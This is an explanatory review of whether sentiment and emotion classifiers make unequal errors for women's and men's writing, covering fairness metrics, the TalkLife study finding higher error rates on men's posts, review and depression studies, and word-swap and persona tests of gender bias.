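# Do Sentiment Classifiers Make Different Errors for Women and Men? Testing, Attribution and the Limits of Inferring Author Gender

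## What does it mean for a sentiment classifier to make unequal errors by gender?

Sentiment analysis is the automatic detection of opinions and feelings in text. A sentiment classifier labels a piece of writing, such as a product review or a social media post, as positive, negative or neutral. An emotion classifier uses finer labels such as joy, anger or fear. Mohammad's *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) traces the field to programs that sorted customer reviews at the turn of the century, and lists later uses. Companies follow how customers respond to a brand, political scientists track opinion about candidates, and health researchers look for signs of depression or monitor the well-being of whole communities.

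The harm a mistake does depends on how the classifier is used. If a support service uses one to find people in distress, someone whose post is missed may get no response. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) found higher error rates on men's posts in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, and they raise this concern about men in particular. If a social scientist is counting sad posts, missed posts distort the count. Correct detection can also do harm. Mohammad cites a report that Facebook told advertisers it could identify teenagers who felt stressed or useless.

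### How a classifier arrives at a label

The simplest tools are word lists, also called lexicons or dictionaries. To build VADER, a free one for social media text, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of some 9,000 words, slang terms and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and kept about 7,500 on which the raters roughly agreed. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The program finds the listed words in a text, adjusts their scores using five rules, and adds them up. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen a score, words like "extremely" or "marginally" raise or lower it, a negation just before a word reverses it, and "but" shifts the weight to whatever follows.

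One of their sentences is "The food here is great, but the service is horrible." VADER halves the score for "great" from 3.1 to 1.55 and multiplies the score for "horrible" by 1.5, from −2.5 to −3.75. The sum is −2.2, so the sentence is classified as negative. To assign the final label, VADER rescales the sum to between −1 and 1. Scores of 0.05 and above usually count as positive, scores of −0.05 and below as negative, and scores in between as neutral.

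LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program popular with psychologists, sorts words into categories without grading their strength. The edition that Hutto and Gilbert describe gave equal weight to all of its 406 words for positive emotion and 499 for negative emotion, so "okay" food scored as high as "exceptional" food. The NRC lexicon links words to eight emotions, including joy, sadness, anger and trust. Mohammad and Turney built it by paying online workers to judge which emotions go with which words (*Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon*, 2013).

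Anyone can look up why a word list scored a text as it did, but the list can score only the words it contains. Hutto and Gilbert found that LIWC and several other lists wrongly classified many tweets as neutral, presumably because the lists lacked the slang and emoticons that expressed the sentiment. Word lists can also miss sentiment expressed in ordinary words. Mohammad's example is "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which is plainly a complaint but contains no overtly negative word.

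To build a trained model, developers take a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already processed a large body of text, and train it further on texts labeled for sentiment, a step called fine-tuning. The resulting model can take context into account, but nobody can explain its scores by consulting a list, and it may reproduce mistakes in the labels it learned from. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) cites evidence that the length and formality of a text also influence such models' scores.

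The newest approach needs no labelled training set for the task. A user writes an instruction to a large language model, the kind of general-purpose system behind ChatGPT, and uses the model's answer as the label. Smirnov and colleagues gave nine such models a short instruction to choose "negative", "neutral" or "positive" for each post.

Which approach is most accurate depends on the task. Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, compared all three on 400 posts from two British online communities for people with lung conditions. Prompted language models matched the majority label of five experts on 81–89% of the posts, while word lists and fine-tuned models based on BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, matched it on 48–72%. In *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (2025), by contrast, fine-tuned models reached at least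 80% accuracy in distinguishing six emotions, and prompted language models only about 50%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues wrote the experts' labelling rules into the prompts, and they fine-tuned BioBERT on tweets, which are a poor match for long forum posts about illness. Neither comparison bears on gender. The platform supplied the health posts without demographic information, so we can't tell from an accuracy of 85% on those posts whether the classifier works equally well for women and men.

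### Three findings that share the name "gender bias"

Researchers use "gender bias" to describe several different findings about sentiment tools, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A sentiment classifier makes unequal errors by gender when it misclassifies texts written by men more often than texts written by women, or the reverse. Gender here refers to the author, and the text itself need not mention gender.

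A classifier's output may also depend on the gender of the people a text mentions. It might rate a sentence about an angry woman as angrier than the same sentence about a man. Researchers look for this with word-swap tests, which change only a gendered word or name and check whether the output changes. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran such tests on a large scale in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. A woman can write about her brother and a man about his mother, so author gender and mentioned gender vary independently. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) keep them apart for this reason in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, and add the gender of the person addressed. They argue that each of the three can affect word choice differently.

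Finally, the labels may depend on the annotator, the person who reads a text and decides what it expresses. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared the labels that women and men gave in four datasets. To estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, the researchers randomly reassigned the annotators to two groups up to 10,000 times and measured the difference each time. Only the sentiment dataset, with more than 1,400 annotators, showed a difference larger than chance would be likely to produce. Men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often, while women more often chose neutral or the extremes. The researchers found no significant difference for emotions in news headlines, but only three women and three men had labelled those, too few to rule one out. A classifier can learn annotators' habits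 from its training labels, but a difference between annotators does not show whose posts the classifier gets wrong.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier only flags sad posts, and we know whether each post is truly sad. We might know this from a self-label, which the author assigned, or a third-party label, which someone else or a model assigned. The choice matters a good deal, but we can set it aside for the arithmetic.

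Now give the classifier 1,000 posts by women, of which 300 are sad, and 1,000 posts by men, of which 200 are sad. Let it catch 80% of the sad posts and wrongly flag 10% of the others, whoever wrote them. A confusion table sets the truth against the classifier's output:

| Posts | Flagged as sad | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, sad | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Women, not sad | 70 | 630 | 700 |
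| Men, sad | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Men, not sad | 80 | 720 | 800 |

All the usual measures of performance are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | sad posts as a share of all posts | 30% | 20% |
| True positive rate | flagged sad posts as a share of sad posts | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | flagged posts that are not sad, as a share of all posts that are not sad | 10% | 10% |
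| Output rate | flagged posts as a share of all posts | 31% | 24% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions as a share of all posts | 87% | 88% |
| Precision | flagged sad posts as a share of flagged posts | 77% | 67% |

This example assumes that the classifier has the same chance of detecting a sad post, and the same chance of wrongly flagging a post that is not sad, whether a woman or a man wrote it. It still flags 31% of women's posts and 24% of men's, because the women wrote more sad posts. Someone who looked only at the output might mistake this difference for a stereotype about emotional women.

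Accuracy also misleads, though less obviously, because it depends on the share of a group's posts that are sad. The classifier is right about 80% of sad posts and 90% of the rest, so if *b* is the share of sad posts (the base rate), its accuracy is 0.8*b* + 0.9(1 − *b*) = 0.9 − 0.1*b*. A group with a larger share of sad posts will therefore have lower accuracy, and this accounts for the entire one-point difference between women and men. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that when groups differ in their base rates, a model's average performance can differ between them even though its error rates, given the true label, are the same.

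It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook unequal errors because accuracy is equal. For example, the women's figures could stay the same while the classifier catches only 55% of men's sad posts and wrongly flags 5% of their other posts. It would then label 110 of the men's 200 sad posts and 760 of their 800 other posts correctly, or 870 of 1,000 in all. Accuracy would be 87% for both genders, but the classifier would miss 45% of men's sad posts and 20% of women's.

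So neither average output nor overall accuracy can test for unequal error, because both depend on how often each group expresses the emotion as well as on how the classifier behaves.

### Which kind of equality the question calls for

Demographic parity, one of several criteria in the algorithmic fairness literature, requires a classifier to flag the same share of women's and men's posts. In the first example, the classifier would have to hide a real difference in sadness to meet this criterion. That makes it unsuitable for a measuring instrument, whatever its merits for allocating jobs or loans.

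Predictive parity requires equal precision. It suits someone who has to decide how far to trust the flags. A counsellor reviewing the flagged posts in the first example would find that 77% of the women's and 67% of the men's were really sad. This gap, too, exists only because the base rates differ. If the true and false positive rates are fixed and above zero, precision rises with the base rate, because there are more sad posts to find and fewer others to flag by mistake. A classifier that catches some sad posts and makes some false alarms therefore cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates when one group writes a larger share of sad posts than the other.

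Separation is the criterion that fits the question of unequal errors. It requires that, among posts with the same true label, the classifier's output does not depend on author gender. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines as "equalized odds". *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes the more descriptive name "error rate balance", and also a weaker version, equality of opportunity, that requires only equal true positive rates. Because the weaker version covers only missed emotions, a classifier could satisfy it and still wrongly read sadness into women's posts more often than into men's.

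The error gap measures how far a classifier departs from separation. It is the error rate on men's texts minus the error rate on women's, in percentage points. In the second example, the gap in missed sad posts is 45 − 20, or 25 points. The gap in false alarms is 5 − 10, or −5 points, because the classifier has a higher false-alarm rate on women's posts. An analyst can calculate the gap separately for each emotion. Smirnov and colleagues calculate errors separately for each mood tag that authors had attached to their posts, so that a difference in how often women and men choose a tag is not mistaken for a difference in error.

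Pfohl and colleagues argue that a failure of separation is not always a defect. Imagine a classifier that knows the author's gender and uses it to predict as accurately as possible. It would be more likely to label an ambiguous post "sad" if a woman had written it, because a larger share of women's posts are sad. It would then catch more of women's sad posts but also mislabel more of their other posts as sad. Forcing the error rates to be equal across genders would make the predictions worse. This is a serious objection to defining fairness as separation. It matters less here, because whether a classifier misses more of one gender's emotions is a question of fact, and such a gap affects a support service or a survey of public mood whatever its cause.

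The classifiers that Smirnov and colleagues tested received only the text of each post. Pfohl and colleagues' analysis implies that such a classifier would satisfy separation if women's and men's sad posts were alike as texts and their other posts were too. This would hold however inaccurate the classifier was and however much the base rates differed. If the error gap is larger than chance would produce, then posts with the same label must differ by author gender in some way the classifier responds to, such as vocabulary, topic, length or strength of feeling.

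## Are error rates higher for men's posts or for women's?

Researchers had good reasons to expect either answer. Smirnov and colleagues treated the two answers as rival hypotheses and pre-registered their test, meaning they recorded their analysis plan before carrying it out.

### Two opposite predictions

Classifiers might make more errors on women's texts because their training data contain too little writing by women. A model tends to do best on the kind of material most common in its training data. Smirnov and colleagues cite evidence that media datasets quote men three times as often as women, and that women appear a third as often as men in common collections of captioned images. They also note that automatic captions and facial analysis have often worked less well for women. Annotators could add to the problem if most of them are men and they misread women's writing, because a classifier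 will learn their mistakes as correct labels.

In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025), a model that recognizes emotion from voice recordings scored lower for women than for men, with 28.6 against 44.8 on one test set and 45.8 against 50.4 on another. The scores are based on the true positive rate for each emotion. The training recordings came disproportionately from men, which the researchers think probably contributed to the difference.

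The opposite prediction, that error rates are higher for men's posts, is based on differences in how women and men express emotion. Smirnov and colleagues review psychological research which finds that women are more emotionally expressive, especially with positive emotions, and that men have more difficulty describing their feelings and communicating them to others. A lonely man's post may therefore contain few words that a classifier could connect with loneliness. Smirnov and colleagues also cite a large evaluation of speech in which emotion classifiers were more accurate on women's voices.

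Both causes could operate at once. A classifier might be trained on too few posts by women and still classify them more accurately than men's because their sentiment is plainer. An error gap is only the net result, so we can't infer its causes from the gap alone.

### Posts that their authors had labelled

To measure the gap, Smirnov and colleagues needed posts for which they knew the author's gender and how the author felt. They used posts from TalkLife, a social media platform where people share emotional experiences. Users tag each post with their mood and can state their gender, so the researchers did not have to guess either one.

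Smirnov and colleagues licensed 6,633,562 posts from TalkLife, written by 316,387 users between August 2011 and January 2019. The posts carried 64 mood tags, some too nuanced for a text classifier to distinguish. The researchers kept 16 and grouped them into five emotions and two sentiments.

| Sentiment | Emotion | Mood tags |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Sadness | Sad, Lonely |
| Negative | Anger | Angry, Annoyed, Frustrated, Furious |
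| Negative | Fear | Anxious, Stressed, Afraid, Nervous, Worried |
| Positive | Affection | Loving, Caring, Supportive |
| Positive | Happiness | Happy, Excited |

Users could also describe themselves as non-binary or enter a gender in their own words, but too few did so for a statistical comparison. That left 1,738,282 posts by women and men with one of the 16 tags. The researchers then removed 26,768 posts with fewer than 5 or more than 512 tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). The final sample had 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people, about 12 posts each.

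The researchers ran 18 models on these posts. Their pre-registered plan covered nine: the word lists VADER, NRC and LIWC-22, and six fine-tuned models, two of which come from the same software package. The other nine were large language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. The researchers calculated each model's errors for 23 classes (16 mood tags, five emotions and two sentiments), so they report results for 414 combinations of model and class.

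The models do not all use the same labels, so Smirnov and colleagues converted every output to positive, negative or neutral. For NRC, for example, joy and trust became positive, while surprise and anticipation became neutral. This makes the test lenient. If an author tagged a post "Angry" and a classifier detected fear, the answer counts as correct because both emotions are negative. The researchers suggest that requiring the exact emotion might reveal more errors and a wider gap.

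### Reversed sentiment and missed sentiment

A classifier can get a sad post wrong by calling it positive or by calling it neutral. Smirnov and colleagues measure these mistakes separately. For posts of one true sentiment, let *c* be the share that the classifier gets right, *o* the share it gives the opposite sentiment and *n* the share it calls neutral, so that *c* + *o* + *n* = 1. Then:

- valence error = *o* / (*o* + *c*)
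- salience error = *n* / (*n* + *c*)
- total error = *o* + *n*

In the researchers' example, a classifier labels a third of negative posts positive, a third neutral and a third negative. Valence error excludes the posts labeled neutral, and half of the rest are wrong, so it is 50%. Salience error excludes the posts labeled positive and is also 50%. The total error is two-thirds, which is less than the sum of the other two because they have smaller denominators.

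The denominators also matter when we compare women and men. Suppose that out of 100 negative posts by women, a classifier labels 60 correctly, 20 as positive and 20 as neutral. Out of 100 by men, it labels 50 correctly, 20 as positive and 30 as neutral. It reverses the sentiment of 20 posts in each group, yet the valence error is 25% for women and 29% for men, because the denominator includes only correct answers and reversals, which total 80 for women and 70 for men. A higher valence error for men therefore means that the classifier is wrong more often when it labels their posts positive or negative, not necessarily that it reverses more of them.

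Two of the fine-tuned models, LEIA and SiEBERT, have no neutral label, so their salience error cannot be calculated. The pre-registered comparison of missed sentiment therefore covers seven models.

### Higher error rates for men

The pre-registered models made more valence errors on men's posts in almost every comparison. Smirnov and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which assesses whether two proportions differ by more than chance would likely produce. They set a strict threshold of *P* < 0.001 for the two sentiments, and divided it by five for the emotions and by 16 for the mood tags, because running many tests will otherwise produce some positive results by chance.

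| Level of analysis | Model and class combinations | Threshold for *P* | Significantly higher valence error for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentiments | 18 | 0.001 | 18 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 0.0002 | 43 |
| Sixteen mood tags | 144 | 0.0000625 | 115 |

The error rate was not significantly higher for women in any of these 207 combinations. The 31 combinations without a significant difference are not evidence that the classifiers are equally accurate for men and women. Most of them are for single mood tags, which have fewer posts and the lowest threshold, so a modest gap could easily go undetected.

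The 176 significant results also overlap, so they amount to fewer than 176 separate confirmations. A post tagged "Lonely" counts under both sadness and negative sentiment, and all nine models classified the same posts. The chi-squared test also treats every post as an independent observation, but people wrote about 12 each and one person's posts tend to resemble one another, so the *P* values overstate the certainty of the results. The table does establish that the direction of the gap on TalkLife hardly depends on the choice of tool, since word lists and neural networks work in very different ways and both did worse on men.

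The gap was in the same direction for salience errors, but wider. Classifiers called men's emotional posts neutral more often than women's. A possible exception was the NRC word list, which seemed to miss more of women's negative posts, but this difference did not reach the pre-registered threshold.

With 1.7 million posts, even a trivial gap could be statistically significant, so the size of the gap has to be considered separately. Smirnov and colleagues express it as the difference between the two error rates divided by the women's rate. A relative increase of 10% could mean a rise from 5% to 5.5% or from 40% to 44%, which would have quite different consequences. Their bias attribution factor, which translates the gap into its effect on a count of emotional posts, exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag. It was lowest on average for "Annoyed", "Frustrated" and "Angry",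 and highest for "Excited", "Furious" and "Lonely". The high factor for "Furious" is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which classifiers recognise men's anger but miss their softer feelings.

All nine large language models also had higher valence and salience errors for men. Smirnov and colleagues call these results exploratory. They left the language models out of the pre-registration because running them was expensive and new ones kept appearing, so they had not committed in advance to a list of models or a prompt. Still, it would be hard to attribute nine results in the same direction to a lucky choice of models, particularly when the pre-registered tools showed the same pattern. Human readers also made more errors for men in a much smaller set of texts.

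The first prediction failed on this platform. Any disadvantage women may have in training data did not give them higher error rates. The second prediction got the direction right, but that does not confirm its explanation, because Smirnov and colleagues did not measure how openly each author expressed emotion. They leave the mechanism to later research.

### What the TalkLife test leaves open

Every post in the sample carried a positive or negative tag, so the researchers could measure how often classifiers missed or reversed a feeling, but not how often they detected feeling in a post whose author had none to report. A classifier that generally labels women's writing as emotional more readily would do well on this test, and its false alarms on women's neutral posts would not be counted. It might detect more of the emotion in women's posts without being better at telling emotional posts from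 neutral ones.

TalkLife is also an unusual platform, because people join it to talk about how they feel. The men who join may write more openly than other men, in which case the gap could be wider elsewhere. But the tags and the audience may also encourage a style of writing that is rare on other sites, and we cannot tell from one platform which influence is stronger. All the posts were in English, and none was written after January 2019.

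The language models were modest in size. To protect users' privacy, Smirnov and colleagues ran only open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers and sent nothing to commercial services. They used a single prompt with no worked examples. They say that the bias of larger models and the effect of other ways of prompting remain open questions.

### Earlier evidence from hotel and restaurant reviews

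The first evidence that sentiment tools detect one gender's opinions less well came from TripAdvisor reviews. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, tested a word-list program on reviews of British hotels and restaurants by people living in the UK. Each review came with a rating, which served as the reviewer's own label of how satisfied they were. Thelwall inferred gender from first names and balanced the samples so that each rating was equally common among women and men. Otherwise, a difference in the ratings women and men gave could have looked like a difference in the program's accuracy.

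The program was less accurate for men, and Thelwall concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit. But the study used only one program, whose word list might have caused the difference.

A companion study, *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (2018), did not use a word list. Thelwall instead trained classifiers to predict each review's rating, from one to five, using whatever words, punctuation and short phrases proved informative in the training reviews. The initial dataset contained 3,561,827 reviews of places in England by people who gave a UK location. To assign a gender, Thelwall required a first name of at least four letters that belonged to one gender at least 90% of the time in the 1990 US census. This method was over 90% accurate but discarded about 70% of the data. Each reviewer could contribute only one review, which avoids the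 problem of repeated authors on TalkLife.

Thelwall again used equal numbers of reviews at each rating, in training sets of 1,000 to 8,000, and repeated the procedure 30 times. After training on 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels written by women and men, the better of two classifiers predicted ratings that correlated with the real ones at about 0.78 for women and 0.76 for men. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in real ratings that the predictions accounted for, roughly 61% for women and 58% for men.

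Women's reviews remained easier to classify across hotels and restaurants and across training set sizes, with one slight exception. They were easier even when men had written all the training reviews. This counts against under-representation as the main explanation, at least for reviews, because a classifier trained only on men's reviews should then have done worse on women's.

The two TripAdvisor studies agree with TalkLife on direction, even though hotel reviews cover very different topics from posts about loneliness. Their estimates of size are not comparable, however. They used correlation, which gives a classifier credit for ranking reviews correctly and for near misses, whereas Smirnov and colleagues counted each post as right or wrong. Reviews with the lowest rating also made up a fifth of each balanced sample, compared with only about 6% of the texts on TripAdvisor. Thelwall concluded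 that sentiment analysis can be more accurate for one gender, but warned that the results do not show that it always or usually will be.

### When the task is to name the emotion

Emotion detection requires finer distinctions than sentiment analysis, since a classifier must separate anger from fear and sadness as well as good feelings from bad. In *Examining and mitigating gender bias in text emotion detection task*, Odbal, Zhang and Ananiadou (2022) prepared datasets with emotion labels and the gender they had inferred for each author. They then trained separate models on equal-sized samples of women's and men's texts.

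The models trained on women's texts often performed better than those trained on men's, but for some emotions the two showed opposite trends. A gap in overall sentiment may therefore not reappear for every emotion.

The comparison also concerns a slightly different question from the TalkLife study. Smirnov and colleagues held each classifier fixed and varied the author, while Odbal and colleagues varied the training text. If women's texts connect words with emotions more consistently, they will make better training material and will probably be easier to classify too, but better training material is not necessarily easier to classify.

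### Depression classifiers give a less consistent answer

Software that screens for depression classifies a person rather than a post, often from hundreds of messages or a long interview, and the correct answer comes from a diagnosis or a questionnaire. People can write cheerful or miserable posts whether or not they are depressed. Errors in depression screening are therefore only indirect evidence about sentiment analysis, although the two tasks share many tools and some uses.

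*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) examined two sets of Twitter users. CLPsych contained 475 people who had written that they had been diagnosed with depression and 475 matched controls. MultiTask, which included some of the same people, had 1,400 in each group. The researchers trained classifiers on features of the tweets, including word frequencies and LIWC categories. They also inferred users' gender and race from the tweets, and kept only the users for whom the inferences were most certain.

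The F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1. On CLPsych, the classifier did badly for women of colour, with an F1 of 0.41, against 0.76 for men of colour and 0.77 for white women. On MultiTask, it failed for men of colour instead. The second column of scores below comes from training on equal numbers from each group.

| MultiTask users | F1, all training data | F1, equal numbers per group |
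|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Among white users, error rates are almost the same for women and men. Among people of colour, the gap is very large, and the gender with the higher error rate differs between the two datasets. Comparing all women with all men would not have shown this.

The results give the under-representation hypothesis weak support. Men were scarcer in both datasets than Aguirre and colleagues expected from surveys of depression, and CLPsych's training portion had no Hispanic or Latino men. Adding data improved performance. But white men did as well as white women, even though men were the scarcer gender. Using equal numbers in training raised the score for men of colour only from 0.45 to 0.48 and lowered the scores for everyone else.

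The reversal may be partly due to chance in a small sample. The researchers had data on so few people of colour that they combined Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one category, and they warn that even this category is too small for firm conclusions. F1 is also an imperfect measure of unequal error, because it includes precision and so depends on the base rate.

Evidence from clinical interviews more consistently suggests higher error rates for men. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) used transcripts of interviews with 85 women and 101 men, whose depression was measured with a standard questionnaire. They compared Mental-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on mental-health writing that they fine-tuned on the interviews, with GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model that they gave one, three or five labelled examples.

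Both classifiers were less accurate for men. Mental-RoBERTa had a balanced accuracy of 0.73 for women and 0.67 for men, and GPT-4o-mini, when given one example, had 0.79 for women and 0.69 for men. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of people without depression whom the classifier correctly identifies as not depressed. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it does not change with how common depression is.

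The two models made different kinds of errors for men. Mental-RoBERTa detected 53% of the depressed women and 39% of the depressed men, a pattern similar to the missed emotions on TalkLife. GPT-4o-mini detected 81% and 74%. Because balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, we can also calculate GPT-4o-mini's false positive rates, which were about 23% for women and 36% for men. Much of its gap in balanced accuracy therefore comes from men wrongly classified as depressed. With three examples, its true positive rates were nearly equal, at 71% for women and 73% for men, but the gap in balanced accuracy remained. A higher error rate for men can therefore reflect either missed distress or false detections of it.

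These findings rest on very few people, including only 19 men with depression. Had Mental-RoBERTa detected depression in men at the same rate as in women, it would have found about ten of these men instead of seven. For GPT-4o-mini, Junias and colleagues describe the difference in true positive rates when the model was given one example as statistically significant, but the *P* value they report is 0.070. Their much smaller *P* values for balanced accuracy come from comparing 20 repeated trials on the same group of interviews. Repeating the trials shows that the result does not depend on which example the model received, but not that the gap would reappear with other people.

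Junias and colleagues also retrained Mental-RoBERTa on equal numbers of women and men with and without depression, and adjusted the training to favour whichever gender the model performed worst on. Balanced accuracy was then 0.73 for women and 0.70 for men. The gap had narrowed but not closed, which suggests that the make-up of the training data or the way the model learned from it had contributed to the gap.

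### A null result and newer models

*Investigating gender and racial-ethnic biases in sentiment analysis of language* (Zhou and Srivastava, 2024) found no evidence of predictive bias by gender, although women expressed more emotion on average and varied more in how much they expressed. In psychological testing, predictive bias usually means that the same score goes with different outcomes in different groups. An employer might ask whether equally positive comments from women and men imply equal job satisfaction. Like precision, this measure starts from the tool's output, so it can lead to a different conclusion about the same tool than an error rate does. The null result therefore conflicts less with the TalkLife findings than it first appears to, and it suggests that unequal error rates need not rule out every use of a sentiment score.

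Newer language models may reduce the gap without removing it. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* compares them with word lists, custom-built classifiers and fine-tuned models on four datasets covering sentiment and psychological qualities such as empathy and resilience. It tests for bias by sex and race and finds the language models' predictions fairer than those of the established methods. This is compatible with Smirnov and colleagues' findings, since a method can be fairer than older ones and still make more errors on men's texts.

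Another experiment suggests that the direction of the gap may depend on the emotion. In *Less Is More?*, 500 people judged the emotion in 250 texts, some with demographic information about the author and some without. They identified the emotion more accurately when it matched a gender stereotype, and large language models produced similar results. If the same holds for ordinary posts, classifiers should do worse on men's posts for some emotions and worse on women's for others. On TalkLife the gap did vary by mood, but in the pre-registered tests classifiers never did significantly worse on women's posts.

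## Do tests that swap gendered words measure the same thing?

Word-swap tests measure something different. They test how a classifier responds to the gender of the people a text mentions, while the higher error rates on men's TalkLife posts concern the gender of the author, and a classifier can have either problem without the other.

### How a word-swap test works

The tester starts with a template, a sentence with blanks such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]." The tester then fills the blanks in two ways to make a pair that differs only in a gendered word, for example "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad". The tester scores both sentences with the system and subtracts one score from the other. If the scores for sadness, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.74 and 0.71, the difference is 0.03.

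A single pair might reflect a quirk of one word, so the tester repeats this with many pairs and applies a paired t-test:

*t* = *d* / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *d* is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of pairs. A large *t*, positive or negative, means that chance would rarely produce a difference this consistent. Subtracting within pairs removes variation unrelated to gender, such as "heartbreaking" scoring higher for sadness than "funny" whoever the sentence mentions. Removing that variation also makes the test very sensitive. With 1,584 pairs, an average difference of only 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05 give a *t* of about 8, far larger than chance would explain.

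This design isolates the cause of any difference in the output, because only one word or name changes. Real posts by women and men differ in many ways at once, so a gap in the classifier's results is much harder to explain. The tester also needs no personal data, because no real author is involved.

But the sentences have no true label, so we can't tell whether 0.74 or 0.71 is closer to the truth, or whether both are far from it. The test therefore can't produce an error rate for either gender.

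### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven sentence templates for *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. Each has a blank for a person, and seven also have a blank for an emotion word. The other four are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market." They filled the person blank with 40 first names and ten pairs of phrases, such as "my sister" and "my brother", and the emotion blank with words for anger, fear, joy and sadness. This gave them 8,640 sentences, which they called the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

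Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested the corpus on entries to SemEval-2018, a competition in which teams built systems to estimate how strongly a tweet's writer felt an emotion, or how positive the writer felt. Fifty teams made 219 submissions. The teams ran their systems on the corpus without knowing its purpose, so they could not tune them to pass. For each submission, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores. They also tested each submission for racial bias, for a total of 438 tests, and divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by that number.

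| What the system rated | Submissions | No significant difference | Higher for sentences about women | Higher for sentences about men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Positive sentiment | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 |
| All | 219 | 52 | 98 | 69 |

About three-quarters of the submissions, 167 of 219, scored one gender consistently higher. More submissions gave higher joy scores to sentences about women, while more gave higher fear scores to sentences about men. The differences were mostly small, averaging no more than 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1 among submissions with a significant difference, although the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34.

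A system could also pass this test while reacting strongly to gendered words, if its differences in each direction cancelled out. On all four emotions, the submissions with no significant difference had larger differences within pairs than the submissions that failed. For anger, these averaged about 0.04 in each direction, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for those that failed. Most of the systems that passed were also poor at rating real tweets, so a pass often reflected erratic scoring more than fairness.

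### Small changes of wording can change the verdict

A few templates cannot represent the variety of ordinary writing. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 40 variants of the seven emotional templates, keeping the content but changing the tense, word order or phrasing. When they ran the gender test on a RoBERTa model, 13 of the 40 variants gave a different result from the original template. Nine lost a significant difference, three gained one, and one reversed direction.

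The biases can be real despite this instability. In *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models*, Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2024) combined the corpus with two other sets of test sentences, one of them written by crowdworkers. They found significant gender differences in emotion detectors built on BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5. In one example, a detector gave "He eventually wants to become a doctor" a joy score of 0.700 and gave the same sentence with "She" a score of 0.506. But the result from any one template is weak evidence of how a system will treat other sentences.

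One remedy is to have a language model write more varied test sentences. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) prompted models to list stereotypes about each gender, write sentences based on them, produce a version for the other gender, and then rephrase the sentences with new vocabulary and grammar. The rephrased sentences exposed biases that the first drafts had missed. However, between 78% and 93% of the first drafts were positive, so the researchers had to ask explicitly for negative ones. Greater variety also doesn't remove the main limitation, because a sentence that a model wrote to order has no human author whose feelings a classifier could get wrong.

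### Giving a language model a gender

Some researchers keep the text the same and change the gender of the person whose feelings a language model has to judge. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) took 7,586 events, such as a serious argument with "a dear person", from a survey in which people described times they had felt a particular emotion. They instructed five models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, to take on the persona of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel.

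The models gave 212,936 usable answers. They named anger 13,173 times when answering as men and 7,042 times when answering as women. They named sadness 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) reports a similar pattern for personas that combine gender with nationality. Models attributed more anger and disgust to male personas, and more sadness and fear to female personas.

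Unlike template sentences, the survey events come with emotion labels from the people who reported them, so Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues could check the models' answers against those labels. They did this for one Llama 2 model, which they told to choose among the survey's seven emotions.

| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Angry events for which it answered "anger" | 93% | 49% |
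| "Anger" answers that were correct | 51% | 81% |
| Sad events for which it answered "sadness" | 88% | 98% |
| "Sadness" answers that were correct | 85% | 46% |

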